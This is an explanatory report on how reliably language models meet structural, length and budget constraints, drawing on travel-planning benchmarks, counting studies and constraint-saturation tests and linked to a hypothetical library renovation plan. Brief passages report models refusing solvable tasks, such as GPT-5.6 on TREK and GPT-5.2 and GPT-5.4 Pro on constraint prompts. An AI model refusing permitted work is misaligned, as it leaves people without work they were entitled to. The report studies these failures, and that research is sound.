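| Requirement | Ordinary, 0.6B | Ordinary, 8B | Diffusion, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five headings present | 32% | 56% | 66% |
| Headings in the right order | 32% | 56% | 66% |
| End marker | 28% | 56% | 26% |
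| Two to four bullets per section | 8% | 50% | 58% |
| No repetition | 74% | 98% | 98% |

Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The first two rows match, which suggests that plans failed because headings were missing, not because they were out of order. Based on the lowest rate in each column, the ordinary 8B model produced a fully compliant plan at most half the time, and the diffusion model at most 26% of the time.

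These results probably understate section compliance for the library plan. Barbour and Zhan tested models that are tiny by 2026 standards, switched off their reasoning, and stopped every output at 256 tokens. A plan cut off at that limit would lose its last headings, so some of the missing sections may be length failures.

Asking the models to criticise and rewrite their own drafts had mixed effects. For the ordinary 8B model, the share of plans with all five headings fell from 56% to 28%. The pass rate for the end marker rose to 100%, but only because a program added the marker wherever it was missing.

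Omissions are much more common when a document needs dozens of sections. In the volatility study by He and colleagues, models failed about half the time on requests for up to 50 sections, and no model completed a request for more than 50. On the 100-section task, DeepSeek-V3 averaged about 21 sections and GPT-4o mini seven. Some models stopped early, while others skipped the middle. One model, asked for 40 diary entries, wrote a fantasy story with chapters 1 to 10 followed directly by chapter 40, so a checker that looked only for the final heading would have passed it.

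A document can also have every required heading but lack required content within a section. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on medical prediction models. The researchers built a checklist from TRIPOD+AI, a guideline on what such reports should include, and gave it to the system during writing. A model judge scored three finished reports against the checklist as 96% complete on average, and a human evaluator scored them as 82% complete.

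The human and the model judge both found gaps in the performance section, which often had too little detail on how the prediction model performed on subgroups of patients or on data from elsewhere. The human was stricter about originality and whether the code was public, and the judge often missed faults in the figures. Three reports are too few for a reliable rate, but the 14-point difference is still a reason for caution about completeness scores that rest on a model judge alone.

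Reports by professionals aren't complete either. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares model-written situation reports on natural disasters with those of humanitarian organisations, using a list of the information such reports usually contain. For Cyclone Idai, drafts from models given the list covered it about as fully as the professional reports did. The professional reports had gaps partly because some formats, such as one-page snapshots, aren't meant to include everything. The researchers therefore recommend comparing a tool with professional reports of the same type instead of expecting a perfect score. That is a sensible way to judge a tool, but it doesn't help an applicant whose regulator returns any report with a missing section.

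## How often plans exceed budgets or break other requirements

A program can check a word limit using only the text, but it also needs prices and quantities to check a budget. A plan's requirements affect one another too, so a cheaper roof for a library might take longer to fit and delay the reopening.

Much of the evidence on such plans comes from travel planning, where a program can check fares, opening hours and journey times. The model usually works as an agent, meaning it calls search tools to look up flights and hotels before it writes the plan. No checker reviews the plan before the agent submits it, so these results still show what models do without outside enforcement.

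### TravelPlanner in 2024

TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark, asks an agent to search six databases and plan a multi-day trip. It checks each plan against 13 constraints, some based on common sense and others set by the traveller, such as the budget. According to *TREK*, the benchmark's GPT-4-Turbo agent met all the constraints in 0.6% of cases.

Searching was only part of the difficulty. Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?*, report that GPT-4-Turbo reached just 4.4% on the benchmark, a result from the version that supplies all the necessary information in advance. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same advantage on 1,000 test requests:

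| What the prompt contained | Commonsense constraints met | Plans meeting all of them | Traveller's constraints met | Plans meeting all of them | Fully correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All information, no examples | 60.8% | 3.5% | 13.6% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| Relevant information, no examples | 70.3% | 12.3% | 25.0% | 10.7% | 2.7% |
| Relevant information, two examples | 80.9% | 22.4% | 34.3% | 16.7% | 6.5% |

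Even in the best setting, the model met 81% of the individual commonsense constraints, but only 22% of its plans met all of them. Removing irrelevant information from the prompt helped, as did including one or two worked examples, but four or five examples gave worse results than two. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are mainly a baseline for measuring later progress.

### DeepPlanning's travel and shopping tasks

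DeepPlanning has 120 trip-planning tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. For a trip, the agent has nine search tools and real data on Chinese cities, and it must produce a minute-by-minute schedule with itemised costs. The agent can discover some obstacles only while searching, such as a museum that closes on the planned day or a flight with two seats left for a party of four. Zhang and colleagues built each task by adding constraints to a basic trip or shopping list and adjusting the database until exactly one best solution remained.

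Code scores each plan in two parts. The commonsense score covers the eight groups of feasibility checks described earlier. The personal score is 1 if the plan meets all the traveller's requests and 0 otherwise. In the January 2026 paper, the best model, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, averaged about 86% across the two scores, but only 35.0% of its plans were fully correct. By March, Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5%. The table shows selected March results, averaged over four runs.

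| Model | Commonsense score | Trips meeting all personal requests | Fully correct trips | Fully correct shopping carts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 61.5% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus, no reasoning | 83.6% | 79.9% | 26.3% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 57.7% | 5.9% | 61.6% |
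| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 54.3% | 29.9% | 0.4% | 13.1% |

GPT-5.2 beat Opus 4.6 on both partial scores, but far fewer of its trips were fully correct. On average, GPT-5.2 failed 0.9 of the eight commonsense groups per trip and Opus 4.6 failed 1.1. However, 48% of GPT-5.2's trips met every personal request but failed on common sense, compared with 19% for Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6's failures must have been concentrated in fewer trips. A traveller who needs a usable plan would be much better off with Opus 4.6, despite its lower partial scores.

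Reasoning before answering helped Claude Opus 4.5 a lot, and GPT-5.2 even more. Without it, Claude's score fell to 6.7%. Qwen 3.5 Plus did slightly better without reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues examined 80 failed trip plans by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common fault, with 101 instances, was decisions that didn't fit together, such as two activities scheduled at the same time. In 86 cases, the plan ignored a constraint that the traveller hadn't stated, such as the number of seats left. Sometimes the agent looked up the right price and then wrote a different one in the plan.

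In the shopping tasks, the agent has to find the cheapest combination of products and coupons, and its cart must contain exactly the right products. A cart well under the spending limit still fails if another choice would have been slightly cheaper, so the shopping scores don't measure how often agents stay within budget. The March update also corrected some of the shopping tasks and answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning went from 10.6% in the paper to 38.0% on the new leaderboard, so shopping scores from the two versions can't be compared reliably. Travel scores did not change for models that appear in both versions.

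Later results mostly confirm the gap between partial and full success. In *HyperMCTS* (September 2026), a paper on search methods for agents, the small model Qwen3.6-27B averaged 74.2% on the two travel scores but got only 10.4% of trips fully right. The paper's search method raised that share to 33.8%. The paper still used Opus 4.6's leaderboard result as a reference point for shopping, so 61.5% may still have been the best published travel score then.

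### A budget failure step by step

The DeepPlanning paper includes a sample plan for three people who travel from Hefei to Nanjing and stay one night. Train tickets, meals and entry fees are priced per person, hotels per room per night, and taxis per vehicle. The costs in yuan are:

```
trains    (67 + 67) × 3 people                       =   402
taxis     31 + 29 + 22 + 21 + 21 + 29 + 58           =   211
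hotel     441 × 2 rooms × 1 night                    =   882
meals     (99 + 294 + 53) × 3 people                 = 1,338
tickets   30 × 3 people                              =    90
total                                                = 2,923
```

Suppose the travellers had set a limit of 2,500 yuan, and the model mistook the birthday dinner's per-person price of 294 yuan for the total, which was 882. It would then calculate 750 yuan for meals and 2,335 for the trip, and report that the plan was 165 yuan under the limit. The travellers would actually pay 2,923 yuan, which is 423 over.

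A checker that reads the stated total would pass this plan. So would one that adds up the listed costs, as the library checker does, because the model's addition is correct and the error is in one of the listed costs. To catch the error, the checker must multiply the price per person by three, the number of people eating. The library plan could fail in the same way if its cost table listed "Windows, $900" when the building needs eight windows at $900 each.

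Similarly, leaving out the taxis would understate the total by 211 yuan, and counting one hotel room instead of two would understate it by 441. Adding up the listed costs would catch neither mistake, only an error in the final addition, which is probably the easiest kind to prevent.

The plan still has to be changed once the error is found. Replacing the birthday dinner with a meal at 99 yuan per person would save 585 yuan and bring the trip under the limit, but the travellers may have asked for a special dinner.

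### TREK's budgets and results

*TREK* is more useful for the library client because it reports budget failures separately from other failures. It has 533 solvable tasks and 267 impossible ones, which the agent should refuse. Agents plan trips in an invented world of 375 cities, with 212,530 records of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars. The scorer prices every booking from this database, so an agent can't pass by understating its costs.

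Of the solvable tasks, 267 have the tight budgets described earlier, 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest valid plan. The other 266 have loose budgets, 35% to 80% above that cost. Every solvable task also comes with a reference plan that passes all the checks, so an agent that fails can't blame the request.

Plans that go over budget earn partial credit:

```
budget score = e^(-4 × overspend / budget)
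```

By this formula, the Nanjing trip, which was 17% over its limit, would score 0.51. The main result excludes partial credit and includes only plans that pass every check. GPT-5.6 produced such plans for 46.2% of the solvable tasks. The runner-up, Kimi-K2.5, did so for 17.1%, and the median of the 15 agents was 6.6%.

The other columns below give the share of solvable tasks on which each agent failed each check. Explicit requirements include named hotels, car types and attractions, and basic completeness, such as somewhere to sleep every night. Unstated needs are facilities that suit the type of traveller, and their failure rate covers only tasks that name a type. The timing check tests whether the traveller can get from one event to the next on the same day.

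| Agent | Fully correct | Failed budget | Failed explicit requirements | Failed unstated needs | Failed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 5.3% | 12.8% | 53.7% | 13.3% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1% | 8.3% | 19.3% | 73.1% | 50.7% |
| GLM-5 | 13.1% | 10.1% | 21.8% | 72.2% | 55.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 12.0% | 17.3% | 26.8% | 79.3% | 63.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 11.8% | 18.6% | 21.2% | 73.6% | 61.0% |
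| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 42.2% | 82.6% | 55.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 7.5% | 25.9% | 52.5% | 78.9% | 76.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 6.6% | 16.3% | 42.6% | 74.9% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5.8% | 30.2% | 49.0% | 79.7% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 8.6% | 15.0% | 77.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9% | 32.3% | 43.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% |
| Nova-2-Lite | 2.6% | 35.5% | 63.2% | 89.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.4% | 45.0% | 75.4% | 91.2% | 71.3% |
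| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4% | 56.7% | 59.7% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Nova-Pro | 0.0% | 27.0% | 78.2% | 89.6% | 89.5% |

The median failure rate was 18.6% for budgets and 42.6% for explicit requirements, so the budget was easier for most of these agents to meet. GPT-5.6 met both on somewhere between 82% and 87% of tasks, well above its overall rate of 46.2%.

The budget column probably overstates how often agents overspent, because it appears to count refusals as failures. GPT-5.6 failed the budget check on about 28 tasks, but *TREK*'s refusal figures imply that it wrongly refused about 27 solvable tasks. If those refusals were counted as failures, GPT-5.6 hardly ever submitted an over-budget plan. The same subtraction leaves about 9 over-budget plans for Kimi-K2.5 and about 123 for Qwen3-Next-80B, so overspending was still a problem for some weaker agents.

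Most of GPT-5.6's failures concern unstated needs, and it passed each of the other checks on at least 86.7% of tasks. These needs are only partly unstated, because the request does say who the trip is for, such as elderly travellers or someone with pets, but doesn't list the facilities they need. The instructions also warn agents that bookings must suit the travellers. For a traveller with pets, a hotel passes if it has at least one item from a list that includes pet-friendly rooms and pet beds.

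A trip can involve many of these checks, even if each one sounds easy. With two types of traveller and three cities, the hotels and attractions alone could require twelve. As with the constraints on a document, a low failure rate on each check can still produce a high chance of failing at least one. The researchers also chose the lists of facilities themselves, partly because a program can check them. A traveller might be happy with a plan that fails one of these checks, but a plan that goes over budget breaks a limit the traveller set.

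The share of plans that are fully correct can depend heavily on which checks a benchmark includes. DeepSeek-V3.2 was nearly as good as GPT-5.6 on budgets and explicit requirements, but it failed the timing check on 85.4% of tasks, so few of its plans were fully correct. Agents had a free tool that gave the exact minimum travel time between two places, but Qwen3-Next-80B used it on 95.6% of tasks and still failed the timing check on 93.8%.

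*TREK* did not test GPT-6 or any Claude model, so 46.2% is best read as a lower bound on what leading models could do in late 2026. Each agent had only one run, so small differences in the table mean little, but GPT-5.6's lead is far too large to be noise.

### From simulated trips to real plans

The library client can't use these rates to estimate how likely a model is to overspend on a renovation. None of the benchmarks includes building work, and even among travel benchmarks the scores depend heavily on the set-up. For example, TREK allows 15 searches and submissions per task, while DeepPlanning allows 400 tool calls, and GPT-5.2 used about 224 of them on average.

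In some ways the simulated tasks are harder than everyday ones. Half of *TREK*'s solvable tasks leave at most 10% to spare in the budget, and a client with a looser budget would presumably see fewer overruns. A whole plan also fails if it fails any one of many checks, although a real traveller could often fix a badly timed museum visit in a minute.

In some ways, the benchmarks are easier than real planning. *TREK*'s prices never change, and agents are instructed to trust its database completely. A real hotel can sell out, and a builder's quote can rise after the client has approved the plan. *WorldTravel*, a 2026 benchmark in which agents read realistic booking pages, found that even the strongest systems struggled to coordinate schedules and often missed important details on the pages. A model that does well with a clean price list might therefore do badly with a folder of contractors'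 quotes.

Requests from several people add another difficulty. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), agents had to draw out a group's preferences over several turns of conversation, and no model produced valid plans more than 12% of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 85.2% from a model judge but ranked fifth on how well its plans served the group. Elaborate prompting may not help much, since it brought only marginal gains in *TravelEval* (2026), which scores trips on six dimensions.

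There is also little evidence on whether people would agree with the scores. In *TREK*, 15 researchers and travel professionals rated the reference plans for realism, giving them an average of 4.25 out of 5. Nobody rated the agents' plans, so it is unclear how many of the failed ones a traveller would have accepted, or how many of the passing ones would have proved unworkable at booking. For the library, a small trial would be more informative than any of these percentages. The client could give the model the requirements and quotes from a few completed renovations, then have someone who knows the real costs price the resulting plans.

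## Why a single pass fails

A model that writes a 1,140-word library plan when the limit is 1,000 may have lost count, reached the limit with two sections still to write, or had so many requirements that it was likely to miss at least one. Researchers have found evidence for each explanation, and the right remedy depends on which one applies.

### Losing track of length

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, tested whether models know how long their own texts are. Three small open models wrote summaries of government reports, with targets between 100 and 400 tokens. The researchers then gave each model its own summaries and asked it to estimate their lengths. The estimates were accurate for short texts but got worse as the texts grew, and so did the models' ability to hit the target.

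With ordinary prompting, these models missed their token targets by 52 to 109 tokens on average, and came within 10 tokens at most 15% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B estimated word counts much better than token counts, and it also came closer to word targets, missing by 33 words on average. This is only a correlation, but the models usually came much closer to the target when a program supplied a running count, which is stronger evidence that tracking matters.

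A model's internal activity may also contain information about length that the model doesn't report when asked. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) looked for it with probes, which are simple formulas trained to estimate a quantity from that activity. Before Llama 3.1 8B began answering school maths problems, a probe predicted the answer's length with an average error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. While the model was writing, a probe predicted the remaining length with an error of 37 tokens, compared with 70 for a constant guess.

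So the model has a rough forecast of where its text will end, but an error of around 40 tokens is far too large for an exact limit. The forecast can also change as the model writes. In Qwen3-4B, another small model, it jumped by about 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait" and began to reconsider.

Counting can also fail at the last step, when the model has to state the number. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven older open models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. With common English words, accuracy ranged from 30% to 86%. Qwen 2.5 32B's accuracy fell from 100% on lists of ten to 5% on lists of eleven. When the models answered wrongly, a probe could still recover the true count 85% to 96% of the time.

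Every model here did better on lists of random strings, even though these take about four times as many tokens per item. This doesn't fit the common explanation that models miscount because they see tokens instead of words.

### How a model counts towards a line break

The most detailed account of counting inside a model comes from Anthropic. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width, such as old emails and source code. Nothing in the input gives the number of characters in a token, so the model has to learn this during training. It then works roughly as follows:

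1. Several attention heads, components that carry information forward from earlier tokens, look back to the last line break. Each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since then, at about four characters per token, and corrects for unusually long or short ones. Together they give the number of characters so far.
2. The model estimates the width of the earlier lines in a similar way.
3. Other heads compare the two numbers to estimate how many characters remain. Each is most sensitive over a different range, so together they are more precise than any one alone.
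4. The model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to write, and starts a new line if the word won't fit.

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced this count with the count for another position, the line broke in a different place, which confirmed that the model uses the count. They could also disrupt the count by inserting "@@", which marks the start of a change in some code files. Some of the heads then attended to the "@@" as well as to the line break.

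By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted line breaks with high probability at every width tested, up to 150 characters. But its internal character count was typically off by about five characters, and it became less precise as the line grew longer. The count also restarts at every line break, whereas a 1,000-word plan runs to roughly 6,000 characters. The study didn't cover word counts over whole documents, but if models estimate them in a similar way, the errors would probably be too large to meet an exact limit.

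### Words that can't be taken back

A model writes from left to right and can't delete a word from its answer. This matters more for a cap on total cost than for a banned word. The model can avoid the word "demolish" at each step, whatever it writes later, but it can list jobs that are each affordable and still exceed the cap in total.

Weng, Weng and Cheng, in *CTGBench*, a student project at Stanford, call these local and global constraints. A local constraint, such as starting every word with "A", can be checked from the text so far. A global one, such as writing exactly 20 words, depends on the finished text. They tested five models on 1,837 prompts, some of which combined one constraint of each kind:

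| Model | Local | Global | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9% | 11.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.3% | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.2% | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.6% | 24.6% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.2% | 45.2% | 25.1% |

Every model did much worse on global constraints than on local ones. Many global constraints involve counting, though, so the results don't separate trouble with counting from trouble with committing early. The low rates in the last column may need no special explanation, because multiplying each model's local and global rates gives an average of 15.5%, close to the measured 14.7%. Models can also fail local constraints. When asked for a sentence in which every word ends in "-ly", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one with "flows" in the middle.

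The Summary in the library plan is particularly awkward because it comes first, so the model writes it first, while most people would write it last. If the model states a total cost there, the cost table it writes later has to match.

The word limit can fail in a similar way. A plan that has reached 950 words without its Budget and Risks sections has broken no rule yet, but it has almost no room left for them. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* formally distinguishes texts that can be completed correctly at some length from those that can be completed within the remaining tokens.

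In principle, a model could avoid such dead ends by considering, before each word, every way the text might continue and how likely each is to meet the constraint. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that doing this exactly is computationally intractable in the worst case, and suggests that this is why models often miss a verse form by one syllable. But the worst-case result has little bearing on simple rules such as a word limit, which a program can track with a single number.

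Models that reason before answering can partly avoid the problem, because they can draft, count and revise. In Vasileva's example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write seven sentences whose word counts read the same in both directions. It drafted sentences, counted their words and corrected some of them. Its final answer had sentences of 8, 9, 12, 20, 12, 10 and 9 words, so two of the three pairs that should have matched differed by one word.

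### Many constraints at once

Vasileva's Constraint Saturation Evaluation is the most thorough test of what happens as constraints accumulate. It uses 36 types of constraint, including exact word counts, banned letters, required tables, sums of numbers and the order of sentences. A program combined between 1 and 12 of them in each prompt, rejected combinations it could show were impossible, and shuffled the order of the rest. A typical prompt asked for a short essay on renewable energy with three paragraphs, no letter "e", no word longer than eight letters, and three required words. Fifteen models answered about 4,500 prompts each, and programs made all 369,753 checks.

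With one constraint, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time on average. The per-constraint pass rate for *k* constraints closely followed this formula:

```
per-constraint pass rate = 72.0% × 0.922^(k - 1)
```

Each added constraint therefore cut the average pass rate to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. The prompts with more constraints didn't contain harder types of constraint, so the decline seems to come from the number of constraints.

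The rate of meeting every constraint fell much faster, to 5.7% with eight constraints and 1.4% with twelve. The last column below shows the smallest number of constraints at which each model met them all less than half the time.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Below half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
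| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.4% | 16.9% | 14.7% | 11.8% | 1 |

Adding constraints makes a fully compliant answer less likely because the model has more checks to pass and becomes less reliable on each one. If GPT-5.5 had kept its 98.4% per-constraint rate and its failures were independent, it would have met eight constraints together 88% of the time. At its actual rate of 80.2%, the same calculation gives 17%.

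### Are the failures independent?

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent, but her own totals don't follow from simple multiplication. With eight constraints, the average per-constraint rate was about 41%:

```
multiplying the overall average:  0.41^8                             = 0.08%
treating each model separately:   average of the 15 models' rates^8  = 1.5%
measured:                                                              5.7%
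```

The first line is wrong because it averages the models before multiplying. Suppose one model meets 80% of individual constraints and another meets 2%. Their average is 41%, which would predict that they meet all eight constraints less than 0.1% of the time. But the better model meets all eight about 17% of the time and the other almost never does, so the pair averages about 8%. In the real data, GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three quarters of the 1.5%.

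Unequal difficulty among constraints can raise or lower the share of prompts in which a model meets all of them. For example, a model might meet easy constraints 95% of the time and hard ones 65% of the time, for an average of 80%. If half the prompts contain eight easy constraints and half contain eight hard ones, it meets all eight in 35% of prompts. If every prompt contains four of each, it does so in 14.5%, slightly less than the 17% it would reach if every constraint had an 80% success rate. When a program draws constraints at random, these effects roughly cancel, so unequal difficulty could explain the remaining gap only if easy constraints tended to appear together. That is possible, since the program rejected about 82% of the combinations of eight.

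More likely, some failures occur together. An essay with the wrong number of sentences fails every constraint that depends on that number, and a refusal fails nearly every constraint. Such outputs lower the average without making other outputs fail. The strongest models show the same pattern individually. Multiplication gives GPT-5.5 a 40% chance of meeting six constraints together and Claude Opus 4.7 a 33% chance of meeting five, but each succeeded at least 50% of the time.

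Vasileva's main evidence for independence is the weak correlation between failures on different constraints. It averaged 0.067 across pairs, where 1 means that two constraints always fail together. But eight constraints form 28 pairs, and small correlations can add up. She also compared the measured totals with a prediction based on independence, and models beat it by 26 points even with one constraint. Dependence between constraints can't explain the gap when there is only one, so the prediction must be too low. It appears to use each constraint's average over all prompts, including those with many constraints, and Vasileva attributes the excess to such a base-rate effect.

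For the library client, multiplying the pass rates for the individual constraints gives a useful warning, but it probably underestimates how often a model will meet all of them together. It is better to measure that rate directly for the particular model.

Real requirements can also conflict in ways this test doesn't cover. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) points out that simplifying a passage changes its length and that shortening it can remove facts. Similarly, adding a missing job to the library's cost table raises both the total and the word count.

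Other studies have found the same decline with different tasks. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) had five models write essays under 10 to 160 rules, most of them about words to include or avoid, and the share of perfect responses fell as rules were added. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) gave coding agents the same programming tasks with more and more requirements about structure. Capable agents' scores on tests of whether the software worked fell by 30 points on average. Adding constraints can therefore reduce performance on the main task as well as compliance with other constraints. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), a review of such studies, reports an extreme case where a requirement about form cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

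### Running counts decline fastest

In Vasileva's tests, constraints on the structure or order of the text lost about twice as much of their original pass rate with each added constraint as constraints on particular words or letters did. The table compares how often models met each constraint when it was the only one with how often they met it across all prompts.

| Constraint | Alone | All prompts |
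|---|---|---|
| Exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Minimum words in every sentence | 98% | 53% |
| Table of a given size | 94% | 64% |
| Exact number of bullet points | 99% | 67% |
| Include certain words | 98% | 80% |
| No digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid one word | 98% | 90% |

Vasileva argues that a model must track some constraints throughout the text but can meet others with a single decision. As evidence, she compares the pass rate with a graded score that gives credit for near misses. Where the score was much higher than the pass rate, the pass rate tended to fall faster as constraints accumulated. For a rule against repeating any word, the score was 78.6% and the pass rate 28.4%. She takes this to mean that models understood the rule but failed to keep to it.

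The explanation fits counts better than bans. A ban on a word or a digit also applies to the whole text, but the model can follow it without remembering what it has written. Avoiding a letter is harder, and models managed it only 47% of the time even when it was the sole constraint. They avoided it almost as often with eight or more constraints, and 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the text, so the models don't seem to be gradually losing track.

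Part of the pattern may also come from the scoring, because a graded score can give partial credit to a text that is close to a word count but not to one that is missing a required word.

On this evidence, a model given a crowded prompt should follow the library plan's five section names more reliably than its word limit or budget. However, these essays were all short, with word targets of 40 to 60, and models follow requirements less reliably over longer stretches. *Instruction Capacity* reports that compliance fell between the first and last turns of a conversation, by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several.

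### Too little room to answer

Some failures in these tests come from the settings. Vasileva limited most models to 4,096 output tokens, which had to cover both the reasoning and the answer. A model that reasoned at length could run out before it finished, or omit the markers that the checker looked for. Raising the limit to 16,384 tokens moved Claude Opus 4.7 from tenth to second among the 15 models.

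Only Claude Opus 4.7 received the larger token allowance in the main comparison, so the ranking is unfair to other models that reason at length. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, marked its answers properly in only 73% of responses. In a separate test with more tokens, it kept 88% of its pass rate with each added constraint instead of 73%, and its pass rate first fell below half at five constraints instead of three. The steep declines for DeepSeek, and perhaps for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, therefore reflect both real difficulty with the constraints and too few tokens. If more constraints lead to longer reasoning, as seems likely, a fixed allowance will also make the decline look steeper than it is.

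Some models refused requests that were possible to fulfill. Refusals made up about half of the failures on such prompts for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, and 17% for GPT-5.5.

### What better models would change

The allowance is a setting, so a developer can fix that problem by raising it, without waiting for a better model. Unnecessary refusals already seem to be declining with newer models.

Miscounting will probably decline too, at least in short texts. The correct count is often present inside the model, and larger models are better at reporting it. In the list test, Qwen 2.5 was right 58% of the time with 14 billion parameters and 86% with 72 billion. It is less clear how much this will help with documents of several thousand words.

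Committing early is harder to remove, because it comes from how the model produces text. More reasoning helps if the model uses it to settle the costs before writing the Summary, but this takes extra tokens. Training alone may not be enough. Weng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on its own successful answers, which raised its local pass rate by 19 points but its global pass rate by only 3. For the 70B model, the local rate rose by 6 points and the global rate fell slightly. They tried only this method, and one that rewards good intermediate steps might do better.

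Failures compound whenever a model has some chance of missing each constraint, but the effect could become negligible. If a model met each constraint 99.9% of the time and its failures were independent, it would meet all twelve 98.8% of the time. But it would have to keep that rate with all twelve present, and GPT-5.5, which was close to perfect with one constraint, met only about half of them when there were twelve. Vasileva didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which may well be able to handle more constraints at once.

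Better models can't supply information that the request leaves out, such as how a funder counts words or what a builder charges for a roof.

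## Filters and penalty terms

The simplest way to enforce a constraint from outside the model is to generate the library plan again whenever it fails. A filter does this without giving the model feedback on the failure, so the number of attempts it needs depends on how often the model succeeds by chance.

### How many tries a filter needs

Let *p* be the probability that one output passes the checker. If the tries are independent, all *N* of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so:

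```
chance that at least one of N outputs passes  =  1 - (1 - p)^N
average number of tries until one passes      =  1 / p
```

At a pass probability of 0.3, five tries succeed 83% of the time, and a filter that keeps going needs 3.3 tries on average. But a model rarely has the same chance on every task. Suppose it always passes a fifth of the tasks and passes the others with probability 0.125. Its average is still 0.3, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3, but the filter now does much worse:

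| | Every task at 0.3 | A fifth at 1, the rest at 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with one try | 30% | 30% |
| Success with five tries | 83% | 59% |
| Success with ten tries | 97% | 79% |
| Tries needed for 95% success | 9 | 21 |
| Average tries until one passes | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Easy tasks gain nothing from extra tries, and hard ones use most of them. A developer can't tell which requests are hard from the average pass rate alone, and would have to run each request many times to find out. Measured gains from five retries tend to be smaller than those calculated by assuming that tries are independent. Every filter also needs a maximum number of tries, in case no output can satisfy the request.

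Switching to another model may not help much either. Pyatkin and colleagues gave five models prompts with up to five constraints each and found that most of the models got the same easy prompts right and the same hard ones wrong. Of the prompts that models got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five.

Filtering can become impractical when valid outputs are rare. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 followed the required grammar. At that rate, getting one valid file takes 250 tries on average, and a 95% chance of getting one takes about 750. Two successes give only a rough estimate of the rate, and a stronger model would presumably do better.

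Filtering has an advantage over methods that intervene during writing because it preserves the relative likelihood of the valid outputs. If the model is twice as likely to write one valid plan as another, the filter is twice as likely to return it. Blocking tokens one at a time can distort these proportions.

### Remembering failed beginnings

An ordinary filter discards a failed output and starts again, so the model can repeat the same mistake. Adaptive rejection sampling stores the beginning that caused the failure and excludes it from later tries. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) extends this older method so that each try rules out much more.

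Their running example is a rule that allows only sums of 0s and 1s, such as "1+0+1". Suppose the model writes "0++". The program then does the following:

1. It finds the shortest beginning that can't lead to a valid output, which is "0++".
2. It goes back over the earlier positions and finds every other token that would have been invalid there, such as "+" or "2" at the start.
3. It stores all these bad beginnings in a tree and subtracts their probability from later tries.
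4. It discards the failed output, and the model starts again from an empty page.

In the example, the model has a 30% chance of starting with an invalid token and a 45% chance of starting with "0". After "0" it has a 45% chance of writing "+" and a 55% chance of writing something invalid, and after "0+" it has a 45% chance of writing a second "+". The probability that each method removes from later tries is:

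```
excluding only "0++":                0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45                       = 0.09
excluding every bad beginning found: 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45  = 0.64
```

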